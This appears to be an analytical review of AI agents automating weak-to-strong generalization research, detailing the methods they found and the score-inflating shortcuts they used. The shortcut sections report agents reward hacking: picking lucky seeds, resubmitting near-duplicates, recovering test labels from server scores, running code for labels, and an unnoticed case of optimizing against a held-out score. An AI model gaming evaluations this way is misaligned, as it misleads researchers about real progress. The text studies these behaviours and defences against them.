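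Many attempts may not be enough, even when there is a score to guide them. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), an agent searched for better ways to turn X-ray scans into images. Its score was stuck at about 0.50 for the first 20 iterations and reached 0.62 only after a person began suggesting directions it hadn't tried. The gap between the directed and undirected Claude teams also suggests that human direction helps. But the undirected team nearly tripled the human baseline, and human ideas gave the agents no advantage in the follow-up study. On tasks with a fast, reliable score, human taste is useful, but agents can often make considerable progress without it.

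Models may also acquire research taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, and asked several models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researchers' choices 51% of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. The increase suggests that the models' judgment is improving, but the figures don't show that it is better than researchers' judgment, because the sample included only researchers' mistakes.

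More recent assessments still find a large gap between doing well on scored tasks and doing a researcher's whole job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". METR (2026), which tests frontier models, found that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on Claude Fable 5.1 in tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

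## The training methods the agents found

Wen and colleagues published descriptions and pseudocode for five of the agents' methods. The agents developed all five on the chat testbed, where the student judges which of two replies is better. The methods differ most in whether they get their useful information from the teacher's labels, from what the student learned in pretraining, or from the agreement between the two.

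| Method | PGR on chat | What it does | Main signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels, then on all of them | Teacher's labels |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Weakens the labels that the student has trouble learning | Agreement |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representations | Agreement |
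| EM posterior | 0.78 | Corrects each label by combining it with the student's own opinion | Student's knowledge, adjusted by the teacher's labels |
| Contrastive probing plus evolution strategies | 0.93 | Rewards the student for confident, consistent answers | Student's knowledge |

The two highest-scoring methods rely most on what the student already knew. Five methods are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern raises the question of how much the weak supervision contributed.

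### The 0.97 method is undocumented

The best of these five methods scored 0.93. Wen and colleagues do not name or describe the method that reached 0.97. Two published summaries of the released code, SourcePulse and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, don't mention it either. Both list only baselines, though the second adds that the code includes a file of suggested ideas for new experiments. Outsiders cannot rerun the winning method unless it is in a part of the release that neither summary covers.

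Anthropic's accounts don't make clear which method scored 0.97. In its summary, Anthropic says the researchers later tried the agents' "most effective method" on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Wen and colleagues say that trial used EM posterior. EM posterior's chat score was 0.78, so it can't have been the most effective method unless a later version did much better. The 0.97 method could be a refinement of one of the five or something quite different, and readers can't tell how much it relied on the teacher.

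### Confident labels first

The curriculum is the simplest of the five. For every training item, the teacher gives a probability that A is the better reply. A probability of 0.95 or 0.05 is a confident label, while 0.55 is close to a guess. The method ranks the items by confidence. The student first trains for two passes on the more confident half, then for three passes on the full set at half the learning rate, so that the less reliable labels change it less. It trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of rounded labels, so a label near 0.5 moves its prediction toward 0.5.

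The agents' name for this was "MDL Curriculum", after minimum description length, a principle for choosing between explanations of data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give its usual form:

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log P(x | H)]

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down a model H, and the other term is the number of bits needed to record the data x using that model. A repeating pattern only has to be written into the model once and saves bits on every item, while noise has to be recorded item by item. The agents assumed that confidently labeled items contain more pattern and less noise. But despite its name, their method never computes a description length.

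The curriculum gets all its task-specific training signal from the teacher, so it is the closest of the five methods to the original weak-to-strong experiments. It is also close to earlier methods. Afzali and colleagues had already had success training on a weak model's most confident preference labels, and training on such labels was one of the human-tuned baselines.

The score of 0.68 is hard to explain because the first phase is nearly the same as the confident-labels baseline and the second resembles the baseline that trains on all the weak labels. Neither baseline scored above 0.23. The order could matter, since a student that has already learned a sound pattern may be harder to mislead with bad labels. The learning rate, the number of passes and repeated scoring on the same test items could matter too. Wen and colleagues don't report running both phases with the agents' settings but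 in random order, which would separate these explanations.

### Weakening the labels that the student can't learn

The epiplexity method starts by replacing the teacher's labels. It splits the training set in two, trains one copy of the student on each half, and has each copy label the other half. A copy cannot have memorized the teacher's mistake on an item it never trained on, so the new labels should contain fewer random errors. Systematic errors can remain, because a copy can learn them from one half and repeat them on the other.

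Another copy of the student then trains on the new labels while the method tracks its loss on each item, meaning the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. Each item gets a score:

epiplexity = loss at first encounter − loss at last encounter

A large drop is supposed to show that the item contains something learnable, and a drop near zero that its label is noise. The top 60% of items keep their labels. The rest undergo label smoothing, which moves a label toward 50/50 so that it has less influence on what the student learns:

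smoothed label = (1 − ε) · label + ε · 0.5

The amount of smoothing, ε, is zero at the 40th percentile and grows toward the bottom, slowly at first and then faster. If ε follows the square (1 − rank/0.4)², a label of 0.9 becomes 0.80 at the 20th percentile, about 0.68 at the 10th and 0.50 at the bottom. A final copy of the student then trains on all the items with these adjusted labels. The useful signal is therefore a form of agreement between the student and the label, and a label keeps its original value only if that agreement is high enough.

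The drop in loss is an unreliable measure of this. If the student gets an item right from the start, its loss is low throughout, so the drop is near zero and the method smooths a good label as if it were noise. A wrong label can show a large drop if the student memorizes it over repeated passes. The drop also depends on when an item first comes up, because the student has already learned more when it reaches later items. These problems may be why such an elaborate method has the lowest score of the five.

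The word "epiplexity" comes from Finzi and colleagues, who introduced it in January 2026, three months before Anthropic released the agents' work. They wanted to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Their definition considers every program P that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and picks the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of the two. It is close to zero for random bits, because no program predicts them better than guessing, which takes only a very short program. It is also low for a simple repeating pattern, which needs only a short program, and high for data with rich structure.

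Finzi and colleagues also suggest a rough estimate, the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. Summing each item's first loss minus its last loss approximates that area, so the agents' version is a sensible adaptation. But the original measure applies to an entire dataset, and the agents split it into scores for single items, where chance effects of timing and memorization no longer average out.

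### Keeping the labels that fit the student's representations

The overlap density method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, taken from one of a model's layers, that represents an item. Items that the model processes in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. The method computes one for each training item with the untrained student and then scores the item on four measures:

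- A probe learns to predict the teacher's labels from the embeddings on part of the data and then predicts the rest. An item scores high if the probe would have predicted its label.
- An item scores high if its nearest neighbors have the same teacher label.
- An item scores high if its neighbors are close, so isolated items score low.
- An item scores highest if the teacher is moderately sure, with a probability of about 0.89 for one of the replies. The agents suspected that extremely confident labels rest on a superficial cue and that very unsure ones are noise.

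The method puts the four measures on a common scale and takes their weighted sum. It keeps the highest-scoring half of the items, balanced between A and B, and trains the student only on the teacher's labels for those items. The teacher supplies every label, but whether a label is used depends largely on how well it fits the way the student groups the items. The fourth measure conflicts with the curriculum, which favors the teacher's most confident labels. The agents evidently either found more than one workable way to use confidence or tuned its use to each method.

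Wen and colleagues describe most of the ideas as intuitive but give overlap density as an example of an "alien" one. The name, however, comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* by Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024). They suppose that items can contain easy patterns, which both the weak teacher and the strong student can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. When an item contains both, the teacher labels it correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from that label. The student can then handle items that have only the hard pattern, where the teacher fails. Overlap density is the share of items in a dataset that contain both patterns, and Shin and colleagues found that it tracked how well students generalized.

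Shin and colleagues find these items differently from the agents. They first set aside the items on which the teacher has low confidence, assuming that these have only hard patterns. Among the remaining items, they count as overlapping those whose features closely resemble the features of the hard items. The agents' method never makes this comparison. Its first two measures give high scores to labels that are easy to predict, so an item with only an easy pattern could score well on both, even though Shin and colleagues try to separate such items out. The preference for moderate confidence might remove some of them, but the method still measures how well the labels fit the embeddings more than it measures overlap.

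EleutherAI had already filtered weak labels in 2024, using a nearest-neighbor probe and a logistic probe, the same tools the agents used for their first two measures. EleutherAI removed only a tenth of the data and saw no benefit, whereas the agents removed half, added two more measures and reported a score of 0.75. The models and datasets also differed, so the cause of the better result is unclear. "Alien" is too strong a word for the agents' method, which has a borrowed name and combines familiar parts in an unusual way, though its high score is surprising.

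### Correcting labels with Bayes' rule

EM posterior treats the teacher's label as evidence about the correct answer and weighs it against the student's own prediction. To get that prediction, the method runs the untrained student on each item six times, using three prompt wordings with the two replies in both orders. Each run yields a margin, log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive when the student gives A the higher probability. The margins determine the student's prior, its probability for A before the method uses the teacher's label. If the margins vary widely between runs, the student's prediction is unstable.

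The method estimates the teacher's reliability with a noisy-channel model, which treats each of the teacher's labels as the correct label, sometimes flipped by noise. The model uses two rates, how often the teacher picks A when A is better and how often it picks A when B is better. Both rates vary by item with the teacher's confidence, the size and stability of the student's margins, and whether teacher and student agree. The method has no correct labels to check against, so it looks for the rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

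Bayes' rule then combines the two sources:

P(A | label) = P(A) · P(label | A) / [P(A) · P(label | A) + P(B) · P(label | B)]

Suppose the student's prior for A is 0.7, but the teacher picks B. Suppose the teacher picks B 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The posterior for A is then (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.54, so the method changes the teacher's choice of B into a weak preference for A.

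Small changes to these numbers reverse the outcome. With a prior of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the posterior is 0.43 and the label remains B, as the teacher chose. The label would also remain B with a prior of 0.7 if the teacher picked the right reply 90% of the time, because the posterior would fall to 0.21. If the teacher's choices were unrelated to the right answer, the posterior would equal the prior, and the student would in effect be training on its own predictions.

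The method further adjusts the posteriors, sharpening confident ones and softening unsure ones, and the student trains on them as soft labels. The remaining steps follow expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities, here the correct labels, and refitting the model that depends on them. In each of two rounds, the student trains on the current posteriors, then the method re-estimates the teacher's error rates from the trained student's predictions and recalculates the posteriors. At test time, the student answers without the teacher.

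Statisticians have used EM to estimate the error rates of fallible human raters since the 1970s. Machine learning researchers study the same problem as noisy-label learning and often model how the errors arise. Researchers in a neighboring field, confusingly called weak supervision, combine several unreliable sources of labels with what Shin and colleagues call a label model. EM posterior is much like a label model with two sources, the teacher and the untrained student.

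A disagreement between the student and the teacher doesn't show which one is wrong. If the untrained student prefers longer replies, the method may treat the teacher as unreliable whenever it picks the shorter one, and change its labels. The next round starts from a student with a stronger preference for length. The result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the prior. The method brought no measurable gain in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which Wen and colleagues attributed to the base model's margins being too weak to correct labels.

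### Contrastive probing plus evolution strategies

The method that scored 0.93 uses the teacher least. It builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed CCS as a way to find out what a model knows without using labels or the model's own answers. Burns later led the OpenAI study that introduced PGR.

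CCS turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. The probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimizes

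[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since a statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. One that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both statements has a loss of 1.45.

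Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated zero-shot answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers cut zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower CCS's accuracy. So a model's activations can carry information that its answers don't show.

The agents adapted this to preferences by using each item with its replies in both orders. A good judge should be swap-consistent, meaning that if it gives reply A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first, it should still give A 0.9 when A comes second. The method trains a probe on each of the student's layers and keeps the probe with the lowest loss.

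The CCS probe separates the items into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which label each group gets. Burns, Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by reporting whichever assignment was more accurate. The agents choose the assignment that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. This choice requires only one bit of information, which even a poor teacher can provide. If the probe is right on 75% of items, the teacher is right on 60% and their errors are independent, they agree on 55%. With 1,000 items, that is more than three standard errors above an even split.

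The method also uses the teacher's labels to weight the training items and to fine-tune the student. If the probe and the teacher agree on an item, its weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight is a small fraction of the lower one. For example, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 and a fraction of one tenth, the weight is 0.8 if they agree and 0.06 if they disagree. The method then resamples the training set by these weights and fine-tunes the student for a single pass on the teacher's probabilities, with every item presented in both orders.

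From there on, the method refines the student without any labels. An evolution strategy improves a model by trial and error instead of calculating which way each weight should change. The method generates a small random change δ to the student's added LoRA weights θ, tests the student with the change added and with it subtracted, and moves toward the better version:

θ ← θ + α · (F⁺ − F⁻) / 2σ · δ

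F⁺ and F⁻ are the fitness of the two versions, σ is the typical size of the random changes and α sets the step size. Fitness is the average of this product over 200 unlabeled training items:

(1 − |p_original − (1 − p_swapped)|) · |2p − 1|

Each probability is the student's estimate that the reply in first position is better. The first factor measures how consistent the student's judgment is when the replies are swapped, and the second measures its confidence. A student that gives 0.9 in the original order and 0.1 after the swap scores 0.8. One that gives 0.9 both times, because it always favors the first reply, scores 0.16. An undecided student scores 0.

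This process runs 16 times with different random seeds. At test time, the method averages each student's answer over the two orders. It then converts the 16 answers to log odds, drops the highest 15% and the lowest 15%, and averages the rest.

A student can have high fitness and still be wrong, because fitness measures only confidence and consistency. For example, a student that always preferred the longer reply, with complete certainty, would get a perfect score of 1. The method therefore depends on the first pass of ordinary training to bring the student close to the right concept. The evolution strategy then makes the student apply that concept more confidently and consistently.

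Averaging 16 students over both orders may also inflate the PGR. Averaging usually improves accuracy whatever the labels, and Wen and colleagues don't mention doing the same for the ceiling model. If it added 2 points of accuracy and the gap between the weak and ceiling models were 20 points, the PGR would rise by 0.1 without any better use of weak supervision. A fair ceiling would average 16 students trained on correct labels.

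### Does relying on the student still count?

One could object that the 0.93 method barely tests weak supervision. People want to know whether flawed human judgments can steer a more capable model, and a method that mostly makes the student consistent with itself doesn't seem to answer that. Wen and colleagues defined the problem broadly enough to allow such methods because developers have what they need if a strong model already has the right concept and a few rough labels can bring it out. Simply asking the model wasn't enough to bring out the knowledge. Prompting the untrained student was one of the baselines, most of which scored only about 0.2.

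The setup also pushed the agents to look to the student for further gains, because the teacher's predictions were fixed and a method could extract only so much from them. Researchers with more control over the weak model can get more from it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a weak model with reinforcement learning, measure which outputs became more likely, and use that change as a reward for the strong model. This raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3's score on AIME 2024 from 48.3% to 58.3%. All the supervision comes from the weak model, but the method requires tasks whose answers a computer can check.

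A more serious problem with relying on the student is that its concept may differ from the one its supervisors had in mind. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction step, which can be false. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and related methods on data with a competing feature. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning when the prompt asked about truth. In online comments, toxicity obscured the feature the methods were supposed to find. None of the methods, including new combinations, worked reliably across all the tests.

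Those experiments did not include weak-to-strong methods, in which a teacher's labels can help pick the right concept, depending on the mistakes they contain. Suppose the student can rank replies consistently by quality or by length. If the teacher's labels match the quality ranking on 65% of items and the length ranking on 55%, agreement favors quality. If the labels are biased toward long replies and the figures are reversed, every method that looks for agreement will favor length, and the evolution strategy will then reinforce that preference. Agreement is good evidence only when the two models make different mistakes. The teacher and student here both come from the Qwen family, so they may well share some mistakes.

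The agents' results on chat don't show how well these methods would work given the biases of human raters. Canavan and colleagues warn that testing unsupervised methods only on standard preference datasets is likely to make the methods look better than they are. Chat preference is one of these datasets.

Wen and colleagues don't report two runs that would show how much the teacher contributed to the 0.93. In one, the method would receive randomly shuffled teacher labels, which contain no information about the items. In the other, the untrained student would answer in both orders under several prompts, and the method would average the results. If either run scored close to 0.93, the original score would mostly reflect the student's existing ability and the averaging.

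### How much the agents invented

All five methods draw on human work, some of which reached the agents through the starting directions Anthropic gave them. The suggestion to use interpretability tools could easily have led to a CCS probe, and several of the methods reweight the training data, as another direction proposed. The direction Clark quotes, to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, describes both EM posterior and the 0.93 method fairly well. Wen and colleagues don't trace each method to a particular agent, so these connections are plausible but unconfirmed.

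The agents filled in those outlines themselves. They combined CCS with an evolution strategy, used the teacher to determine the probe's direction, and adapted a measure for whole datasets to weight individual labels. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, a 2026 study of agents that improve training code, reports that its agents also "combine and transfer known techniques" and propose nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

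Few human papers would meet that standard either, and recombining known ideas can be valuable when nobody knows which combination will work. Recombination also makes the results easier to check. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with those solutions themselves. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward research agents only for results, and they suggest training the agents to keep their ideas understandable to people.

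## Recognizing shortcuts that inflate the score

A method can reach a high PGR without being better at learning from weak supervision. Such shortcuts, which AI researchers call reward hacking, are easy to miss because the scoring server receives only predictions and returns only a number. Wen and colleagues report five shortcuts that their agents found. The researchers had not predicted any of them, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

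### Choosing the most common answer in math

On math, where the student judges whether a solution is correct, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so its method ignored the teacher and picked that answer. Anthropic disqualified the method.

Counting answers works because correct solutions all end in the same answer, while wrong ones tend to end in different answers. Suppose a problem comes with ten solutions, of which five reach the correct answer, 12, and the others reach 9, 10, 15, 20 and 31. Accepting only the solutions that end in 12, the most common answer, labels all ten correctly. This raises PGR, which is calculated only from accuracy.

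The student has not learned to check a solution, only to count answers. Testing it on one solution at a time would expose this, because counting fails when there is only one. Counting also produces distinctive mistakes. If six of ten solutions made the same error and reached 15, while the other four reached the correct answer of 12, counting would get all ten labels wrong. A student that followed the reasoning would probably get some of them right.

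The solutions being counted came with the dataset, so the useful information came from whoever wrote them. One could defend counting as a form of majority voting, which often helps language models, but those votes come from a model's own repeated attempts at a problem and so draw on its own ability. Wen and colleagues accept methods that rely on the student's knowledge, but this one used neither that knowledge nor the teacher's labels.

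### Grouping programs by the model that wrote them

Several language models wrote the coding testbed's programs, which created a new pattern because some models' programs were correct more often than others'. An agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which of these groups contained more correct ones. Suppose two models each wrote half of the programs, and 80% of the first model's programs are correct but only 20% of the second's. A method that looks only at which model wrote each program can then be right 80% of the time by labeling all of the first model's programs correct and all of the second's incorrect.

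Wen and colleagues don't explain how the agent identified the better groups without correct labels, but even a poor teacher's labels would be enough to identify them. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on every kind of program, it will label 56% of the better model's programs correct and 44% of the other's. With 500 programs from each, that 12-point difference is nearly four standard errors.

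A student trained this way has learned to recognize a style, so it would have little basis for judging programs from an unfamiliar model. Measuring accuracy within each group can reveal the problem. On equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs from one model, a method that relies on authorship falls to 50%, while a student that can tell correct code from incorrect code stays above that. If the researchers had anticipated this shortcut, they could have blocked it by balancing the labels within each group, just as balancing them within each difficulty level blocked guessing from difficulty.

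### Running the code to read off the answer

Agents also wrote tests for the programs, ran them and used the results as labels. Running a program shows whether it gives the right output, so these labels can be much more accurate than either model's judgment. PGR could even exceed 1, because the ceiling model has to judge programs by reading them.

Running the code, though good practice in ordinary software work, defeats the purpose here because the testbed stands in for work that people cannot check so easily. The agent got the right answers without finding out how a weak teacher could help a strong student judge code.

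How to detect this depends on what the agent did with the results. If it submitted them as predictions, the student will not reproduce those predictions when someone else runs it without tools. A server that accepted the trained student instead of a list of predictions would catch this. If the agent trained the student on the results, the student may really have become good at judging code, because it trained on nearly correct labels, as the ceiling model did. Nothing in its predictions will look wrong, so people would have to read the agent's code and logs to find out where the labels came from. Anthropic recommends inspecting the methods of automated researchers as well as their results.

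### Selecting lucky random seeds

An agent trained students with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring student, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues call this an extreme case.

Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.70, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single seed then scores 0.70 on average. The best of 20 seeds scores about 0.79 on average, although all 20 students are equally good. The excess grows slowly with the number of seeds:

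| Equally good seeds tried | Average excess in the best PGR |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.15 |

Repeating this over several generations can increase the excess. A student trained on the lucky student's answers will tend to behave like it and may get some of the same test items right by chance. The next round of selection then adds more correct answers that are due to chance.

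A fresh test set removes the bias because the winning student was lucky only on the items used to select it. On new items, noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the student averages 0.70.

Fresh seeds are needed too, because seeds can also produce real differences. A student that happened to turn out better than the others will still be better on new items, but the method will not reliably produce another like it. The server also used correct labels to identify that student, so part of the gain comes from supervision that the experiment was designed to withhold. A large difference between the best seed and the average across seeds is therefore a warning sign, and the average is the fairer measure of the method.

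*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for spacecraft control that follows a rule for this. The agent first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It then reruns the best few candidates with new seeds and credits an improvement only if the average gain is at least twice the noise's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a method needs an average gain of at least 0.10.

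Such reruns have overturned results. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) used an agent to search for better methods of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. On one medical dataset, the best run's large lead did not hold up with further seeds. On a dataset of faces, the winning configuration averaged slightly below the baseline across five seeds.

Agents readily exploit random variation in scores by submitting the same or nearly the same work repeatedly. In the follow-up study by Chen and colleagues, rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score accounted for two thirds of the confirmed cheating. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a blog post from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes a Claude agent that decided its score was "noise-dominated" and then submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row. In another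 run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that a language model would grade. They all resubmitted the same text until the grader happened to give it a higher score.

### Recovering test labels from the scores

Agents also used the returned scores to work out the correct labels of a few test items, which raises PGR without improving the student. This can be detected when someone else runs the student and it doesn't reproduce some of the correct predictions. A few labels add little to the score. On a test of 1,000 items with a 20-point gap, five could raise PGR by at most 0.025. The larger concern is that the agent is using the server as a source of correct answers.

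### Why capping submissions hardly helped

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit suppressed the shortcuts only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

The table of seeds helps explain why. Cutting the number of scored seeds from 100 to 10 reduces the average excess only from 0.13 to 0.08, because most of the benefit of picking the best seed comes from the first few tries. A cap does even less to stop an agent from exploiting patterns in the data. If the agent suspects that the most common answer is usually right, it can confirm this with one submission.

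A reader who commented on the Arcadia post had a similar experience with a cap of 20 submissions. Claude was told to write a program that redraws images with polygons, and that the real goal was to do well on a hidden test set. It still spent its last 13 submissions on the same algorithm with different random seeds, trying to lower the validation error.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call submission limits a poorly understood heuristic and propose limiting the information in each reply instead. Their server stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by a set margin, the server returns the new score, rounded. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. If an agent tries 20 seeds, this hides most of the small score differences between them. It also hides the small changes that would reveal individual labels.

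The Ladder comes with a mathematical guarantee, even against someone who is trying to exploit the scores. For k submissions and n test items, the error of the displayed best score grows at most in proportion to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard that returns exact scores, an attacker can make the error grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. On a test of 1,000 items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises that error tenfold but raises the upper limit on the Ladder's error by only about 12%. Blum and Hardt also simulated an attacker who submitted random guesses for 4,000 hidden labels and used the scores to combine them. The ordinary leaderboard scored the combined guesses well above chance, but they did no better than chance on 8,000 other labels. The Ladder's displayed score was only slightly too high.

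*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Giving each of the nine agents its own Ladder would therefore require about nine times as many items as a single Ladder. Since the agents share their findings on a forum, one Ladder for the whole team makes more sense.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether less feedback slows the search, using Claude agents on eight machine learning tasks, including reward modeling. When the server told agents only whether each new model beat the best one so far, they did as well as agents that saw the full scores, or slightly better. Weak-to-strong agents might lose more, because they lack the correctly labeled training data that these agents had and depend on the server to find out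 whether anything works.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test set, or holdout, that can be reused. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a statistic's value on the training data with its value on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. The analyst can then check a very large number of statistics against the holdout, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting.

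To show the danger of an ordinary holdout, Dwork and colleagues generated data with 10,000 attributes and random yes-or-no labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training data and a 10,000-item holdout. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout but about 50% on fresh data. With Thresholdout, the holdout score was no longer inflated, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 attributes did carry information.

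The weak-to-strong server could use the same idea with two sets of test items. It would return the score on the first set as long as the two scores were close. If an agent had fitted its method to the first set, it would find out, and the second set would remain usable.

These tools cannot detect a method that exploits a pattern running through the whole dataset. Choosing the most common answer works just as well on new items from the same source, so it would raise the scores on both sets. Another check from Bertran and colleagues has the same weakness. They give a fresh agent the training data and a short description of a method, but no access to the validation set, and test whether it can match the original result. With descriptions limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, the check caught all 38 models that had badly overfitted the validation set and wrongly flagged 6 of the other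 64. But "choose the most common answer" fits easily into 128 tokens, so that method would pass.

### Why the shortcuts passed the out-of-distribution tests

Out-of-distribution tests are supposed to catch this kind of pattern. For instance, a student that judges chat replies by length will do badly on a test where the better replies are not longer than the worse ones. But Wen and colleagues found that on math and coding, high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the out-of-distribution tests.

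New test items expose a shortcut only if they break the pattern it uses. The math test switched to AIME contest problems, but correct solutions to an AIME problem still agree with one another. The coding test switched to harder problems, but programs that solve hard problems are as easy to run as programs that solve easy ones. It seems likely that the same models wrote the programs for both tests, and if so, grouping programs by author would also work on both. The problems were new to the student, but the researchers probably turned them into test items in much the same way.

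The chat score combines in-distribution and out-of-distribution items, so an agent that picks the seed with the best score selects for luck on both. A good out-of-distribution result is therefore not an independent check on that seed.

A better test would break the suspected pattern, for example by including only one solution per problem or using programs from models that did not contribute to the training data. Someone has to suspect the pattern first, though, and the researchers had not anticipated any of these shortcuts. They concluded that future work should test methods on entirely held-out datasets and have agents work with several datasets and domains during the search. A shortcut that depends on how one dataset was built would then be less likely to raise the score, though it could still work on another dataset built the same way.

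### What this means for the 0.97

Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, so the method that scored 0.97 was not among those it caught. It doesn't say in its summary how it detected them or how many there were. People can easily miss such behavior, as happened in one of the Arcadia runs. The researcher in charge reported afterward that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. When the team later questioned copies of the agents from different points in the run, it found that one agent had been optimizing directly against the held-out score and another had been resubmitting near-duplicates.

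Using chat preference rules out running code and counting answers. Grouping replies by author could work if some of the models that wrote them were better than others, but Wen and colleagues report no case of this. Picking lucky seeds and recovering labels are still possible with chat, because they require only precise scores from the server. Wen and colleagues do not say which testbeds these two shortcuts occurred on.

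Luck alone cannot explain the result. Under the assumptions in the table, the best of 400 equally good attempts would score about 0.15 too high by chance, which would put the true value near 0.82.

Agents that respond to the scores can gain more than luck alone would give them. In the random-label experiment by Dwork and colleagues, reusing the holdout added 13 percentage points of accuracy. With a 20-point gap, that would be a PGR gain of 0.65. But the analyst in that experiment checked 10,000 attributes against the holdout one by one, which gives far more information than the agents would get from a few hundred overall scores. None of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe includes a step that uses the server's scores, although the agents used those scores to develop and tune the methods. The 0.93 method also averages 16 seeds instead of picking the best one, which makes it less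 vulnerable to seed luck. The 0.97 method is undocumented, so there is no similar reassurance about it.

Experiments with other research agents suggest that whether validation gains carry over to holdout data depends on the size of the set the agents are scored on and on how they search. When Bertran and colleagues told Claude agents to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric, validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks, even over hundreds of iterations. The validation sets had at least 5,000 items. When they instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

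In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. It had very little validation data, with results from just six models. As the agent tried 34 candidate methods, the prediction error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model that the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

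The chat search falls between these cases. As far as their account shows, Wen and colleagues did not tell their agents to win at all costs, but at least some of the agents exploited the scores anyway. Most of the rise from 0.23 is probably real for this task and this pair of models. The best method's PGR of 0.94 on math, which the agents had not used to develop it, supports that. The difference between 0.8 and 0.97 is much less certain, because repeated scoring could plausibly explain all of it.

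Someone with access to the winning method could settle most of this by fixing all its settings, retraining it with new seeds, and scoring the retrained models, the teacher and the ceiling model once on new chat comparisons. If each run took two hours at the study's average of $22 an hour, ten runs would cost about $440, compared with $18,000 for the search.

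## Testing the methods on other datasets and models

Even if no shortcuts produced it, the 0.97 score on new chat comparisons covers only one task and one pair of small models. To see how far the gains carry over, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the math and coding testbeds. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable commercial model from Anthropic.

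### Math and coding

Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about double that of the best human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on math but worsened results on coding, which probably means that its PGR there was negative and the student ended up less accurate than its teacher.

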